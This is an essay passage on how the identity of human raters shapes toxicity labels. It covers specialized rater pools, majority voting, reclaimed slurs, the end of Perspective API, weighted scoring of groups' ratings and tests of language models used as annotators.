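The test design favored the model trained on group members' ratings, because it used the same kind of ratings. That model still beat the majority-vote model by only two posts out of 669, and the model trained on outsiders' ratings by about 19. Training on outsiders' ratings alone produced 8 of the 10.9 percentage points of improvement. As on HateCheck, most of the gain seems to come from having suitable training data, and a smaller, less certain part from who labeled it.

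Training a separate classifier for every group also becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) propose a single model with a component for each group of raters and another for each targeted group. With eight of each, it needs 16 components, compared with 64 if every pairing had its own. The model predicts how each group of raters would judge a comment about each targeted group. Gupta and colleagues report better predictions on two toxicity datasets, but the developer still has to decide how much weight to give each of these judgments.

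### The end of Perspective

Perspective will shut down on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and the company's move to new challenges. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun the comparison between Perspective and the three classifiers. An exact repeat was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the model over time without numbering its versions, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

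Hartmann and colleagues also argue that Perspective's labels reflected one company's interpretation of a contested concept. Jigsaw's definition ties toxicity to people leaving a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment in which removing toxic content made people spend less time on social media. They add that Jigsaw's instructions to raters were looser than its published definition, since they let raters call a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people away, while the definition requires both.

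Much of this criticism also applies to the rater pools dataset. Goyal and colleagues changed who answered the questions, but all three pools used Jigsaw's loosely worded form and passed a screening test based on the researchers' idea of toxicity. African American or LGBTQ raters might have defined toxicity differently if asked, and a classifier trained on these labels can't show how.

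## Should raters from the targeted group decide what counts as toxic?

Goyal and colleagues recommend having specialized pools rate any comment that mentions an identity, to check whether people with that identity see it differently from others. They also want specialized pools to label the test sets, so that developers would report which classifier is best according to each group. They point out that the people who labeled Civil Comments and HateCheck in effect decide which toxicity classifiers count as state of the art.

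It is easy to defend asking the group. The harder problem is which label to record when its answer differs from everyone else's.

### What majority voting does to a minority view

Suppose ten people rate a comment that contains a coded insult. Eight control raters answer "not toxic", and two raters from the targeted group answer "toxic". A majority vote labels the comment "not toxic", and a classifier trained on that label gets no information about the two objections. Recording the fraction of "toxic" answers instead gives 0.2, which preserves the objections but could equally mean that two careless raters misread a harmless comment. Only a record of who gave which rating shows that the two objections came from the two raters in the targeted group.

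Hiring more raters at random would not solve this. Goyal and colleagues used a population share of 13.4% for African Americans. At that share, a random group of five raters would include at least one African American about 51% of the time, but a majority only about 2% of the time. For LGBTQ people, at 4.5%, the figures are about 21% and less than 0.1%. Larger random samples make a majority even less likely.

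### The case for letting the group decide

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) gives two reasons to rely on the group a comment targets: its members suffer most of the harm, and they are the most likely to recognize it from experience. Such experience may explain why only African American raters called the "Jus' sayin'" comment toxic.

Finding enough raters from every group for every comment would be expensive, so Fleisig and colleagues built a system that predicts their ratings using two small language models. The first identifies the groups a comment might harm. The second predicts how a particular person would rate the comment, from 0 for "not at all offensive" to 4 for "very offensive". It uses the comment and a short description of the rater, including details like age, race, politics and whether they think toxic comments are a problem. The system selects the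 raters who belong to a targeted group and predicts each person's rating.

Fleisig and colleagues tested this on the large survey dataset by Kumar and colleagues. The system's predictions of group members' average rating were off by 0.59 points on average, compared with 0.76 for a model that saw only the text. In 100 hand-checked comments, the system identified the targeted groups exactly 58% of the time and at least partly 81% of the time. In the other 19%, it would have predicted the opinions of the wrong people. Fleisig and colleagues propose using the system to flag comments for human moderators or for more ratings, and they warn against replacing raters from the group with it. The error rates seem acceptable for flagging comments, but not for deciding what to remove.

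One objection is that removing a comment can also harm a member of the targeted group, such as a drag queen whose jokes a classifier mistakes for abuse. People who suffer abuse have a strong claim to be heard, but that claim doesn't settle how a moderator should weigh the harm of abuse against the harm of silencing someone.

Another objection is that members of a group often disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied this using reclaimed slurs, which some members of a targeted group use about themselves with pride or affection. They chose 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Some of the candidate posts came from the Specialized Rater Pools dataset. Twenty-one raters, all from the targeted groups, said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech.

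Agreement beyond chance was only 0.17 to 0.20 when raters assumed the author belonged to the group, slightly below the reliability of toxicity ratings within the three rater pools (0.20 to 0.27). When they assumed the author did not belong, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.25. Only six to nine people rated each slur, and the researchers recruited them through organizations for people in AI and did not train them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much whole communities disagree, but they do show that belonging to the group doesn't by itself make raters agree.

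Some of this disagreement came from missing context. One person took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements concerned who counted as an insider. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the anti-gay slur, seeing it as a word that mainly cisgender gay men had reclaimed. Using a single LGBTQ pool would mean treating this person and a gay man as equally qualified to judge the slur.

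The author's identity matters too. For posts containing the slur against Black people, Perspective's scores differed from the share of raters who would report the post by an average of 0.42 when the author was Black and 0.14 when the author was not. Raters from the targeted group may know when a word is friendly, but they can't always judge a particular post without knowing who wrote it.

### How well does identity predict a person's judgment?

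Another criticism is that identity is a poor stand-in for what someone believes. In one of the two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. Black raters found these posts slightly more offensive than white raters did, at 3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5, which is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.1.

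Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how they rated posts in African American English, although the study had recruited African Americans partly in the hope that they would speak the dialect. If this result holds more widely, recruiting raters by race may do little to correct bias against the dialect.

The correlation with raters' beliefs is less impressive than it looks, though, because part of it is almost true by definition. The belief scale partly measures whether people deny racial inequality, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. People rarely find a post offensive if they agree with it. A company that selected raters by their beliefs would also have to decide which beliefs disqualify someone.

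Inferring an individual's opinion from a group average is called the ecological fallacy. If 40% of LGBTQ raters and 30% of control raters would call a comment toxic, the groups differ, but the best guess for any one person in either group is still "not toxic". According to the survey *Beyond Consensus*, Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that including raters' demographics in a model brought limited gains. The survey presents this as a warning against the fallacy.

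The results from Fleisig and colleagues seem to contradict this. Adding demographics reduced their model's average error on individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79, and also adding survey answers reduced it to 0.69. But more than 91% of the combined profiles belonged to only one rater, and each rater had judged about 20 comments. The model may therefore have learned some individuals' habits instead of what their groups had in common. *Beyond Consensus* describes later work by Orlikowski and colleagues that also suggests this. When Fleisig and colleagues gave the model only one fact about each rater, the error stayed at 0.88 with race and rose to 1.0 with LGBTQ status.

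Maurer and colleagues also found that in the Kumar dataset, one of the four they analyzed, raters' opinions about a particular comment predicted their ratings better than broad traits did. Only two rater characteristics had a clear effect in all three of the separate subsets they analyzed: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. In two of the other datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself. In the fourth, the characteristic with a consistent effect was a general concern for protecting vulnerable people.

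These opinions about a comment are also close to toxicity ratings. People who want a comment removed naturally tend to call it toxic, and nobody could recruit raters on that basis before showing them the comment. Maurer and colleagues still think rater identity can matter. In one dataset, women seemed to give higher toxicity ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution, and the researchers recommend having many women rate comments that contain slurs against women.

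Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos provide stronger evidence that group identity matters. They looked for polarized ratings, which form separate clusters, such as many 1s and many 5s with little in between. Ethnicity helped to explain the polarization in three of the four datasets, and African American raters stood out in all three, although the effect was positive in two and negative in the other. The direction is hard to interpret because the paper's formula and explanation conflict. A group that is more divided internally than expected gets a positive value under the formula but a negative value according to the explanation.

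Some comments remained polarized no matter how Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos grouped the raters. This happened only in the two datasets with about five or six raters per comment, and they suspect that those raters included too few members of whichever group would explain the split. The polarization may therefore result from small samples rather than from disagreement that no group could explain.

Identity seems useful for deciding whom to ask about a comment, but not for predicting how any one rater will label it. This supports recruiting specialized pools, but weakens the case for treating a pool's average as the view of everyone in the group.

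### Keeping every rating and choosing the weights openly

A developer could instead keep all the ratings, record each rater's group, and decide explicitly how much each group should count. With two groups, the calculation is

score = *w* × (share of the targeted group answering "toxic") + (1 − *w*) × (share of everyone else answering "toxic").

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. The table applies three values of *w* to two comments from the dataset, using the control pool to represent everyone else. On the "Jus' sayin'" comment, the control pool voted 0 to 5 and the specialized pool voted 5 to 0. On the comment about fearing for gay relatives, the control pool voted 4 to 1 and the specialized pool voted 0 to 5.

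| Weight for the targeted group | "Jus' sayin'" | Fear for gay relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Its share of the population | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If a website hid every comment scoring above 0.5, the way it weighted the same ratings would change which of the two comments it hid. With population weights, it would hide the comment about gay relatives and keep the "Jus' sayin'" comment. With equal weights, it would keep both. If only the targeted group's ratings counted, it would hide only the "Jus' sayin'" comment.

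The best argument for this approach is that no alternative is neutral. A majority vote also weights each group, by how many of its members the company happened to hire. *Beyond Consensus* describes the way developers combine ratings as a choice about values as well as a technical one. Existing classifiers contain such choices even if nobody made them deliberately. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

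The company that runs the website will usually decide how to weight the raters. Gordon and colleagues built a system in 2022 that lets a user choose the demographic makeup of a simulated "jury". Fleisig and colleagues object that the user may not recognize which group a comment targets, or may choose jurors who are likely to share the user's view. Recording raters' identities also creates privacy risks, which can be serious for LGBTQ people in countries that persecute them. *Beyond Consensus* notes that most researchers in this area measure gaps between groups without stating what a fair result would be.

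Publishing the weights would let the people affected see the choice and argue against it, though it would not answer these objections. The rater pools dataset makes it possible to do this for two groups.

### When two targeted groups disagree

A comment can also target more than one group. In *IYKYK*, 25 of the 300 posts contained more than one of the three slurs, and one rater was uncomfortable judging posts that also mentioned groups they didn't belong to. Goyal and colleagues leave open what to do when specialized pools disagree, and say the question matters especially for people with more than one of these identities.

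If a commenter accuses Black churches of hostility towards gay people, African American raters might read this as an attack on Black churchgoers, while LGBTQ raters might read it as a fair complaint. Using the higher of the two toxicity scores would protect people from abuse but could silence the complaint. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues evaluate such cases by combining the targeted groups into one, so the group with more raters has more influence, which is the same problem that majority voting has. They acknowledge that their method has difficulty with comments that set groups against each other.

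People who are both Black and LGBTQ might understand the comment best, but they are the hardest raters to find. If the two identities were independent, people with both would make up about 0.6% of Americans, based on the population shares used in the study. The dataset doesn't identify such raters within their pools, so researchers can't use it to learn whether they side with one group, the other, or neither. For comments like this, it seems better to report both groups' scores and have a person decide than to use a formula.

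### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to label text, which again raises the question of who should decide what counts as toxic. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a model can replace a human rater. For each item, the test draws three human ratings, swaps one for the model's rating, and compares agreement before and after. It repeats this on many random samples of items. A model passes if the results give strong evidence that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%.

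With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Agreement rose in 49 of those 71. Higher agreement can mean that the model obscures real differences between people, so it isn't necessarily an improvement. On a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, human agreement was only 0.20. Ten of the eleven models lowered it to between 0.06 and 0.16, and one raised it to 0.22.

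The earlier example with ten raters shows why passing can be misleading. Two raters drawn at random give the same answer 64% of the time, but a model that always gives the eight control raters' answer agrees with a random rater 80% of the time. On comments like this one, the model would score higher than a typical human while never agreeing with anyone from the targeted group. Omar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two groups of raters. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

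A safety label from a model that has passed only the pool-wide test may therefore reflect the majority's idea of what is safe. If the developer keeps only that label, nobody can later change how much each group's view counts, because there are no separate ratings to reweight. Asking the model to answer as a member of a particular group does not reliably solve this. *Beyond Consensus* reports that such personas explain only a small part of the variation in people's ratings and can reproduce stereotypes.

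Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group whose views the model should match. This needs at least three ratings per item from every group, and the rater pools dataset has five. They also advise against using the test where human agreement is below 0.2, because a model giving random answers can then pass. The African American pool, with a reliability of 0.202 for toxicity, would barely qualify. A model that passed in every pool could still miss the views of a minority within a group, such as trans people in an LGBTQ pool, because it would only have matched what the members of each pool tend to agree on.
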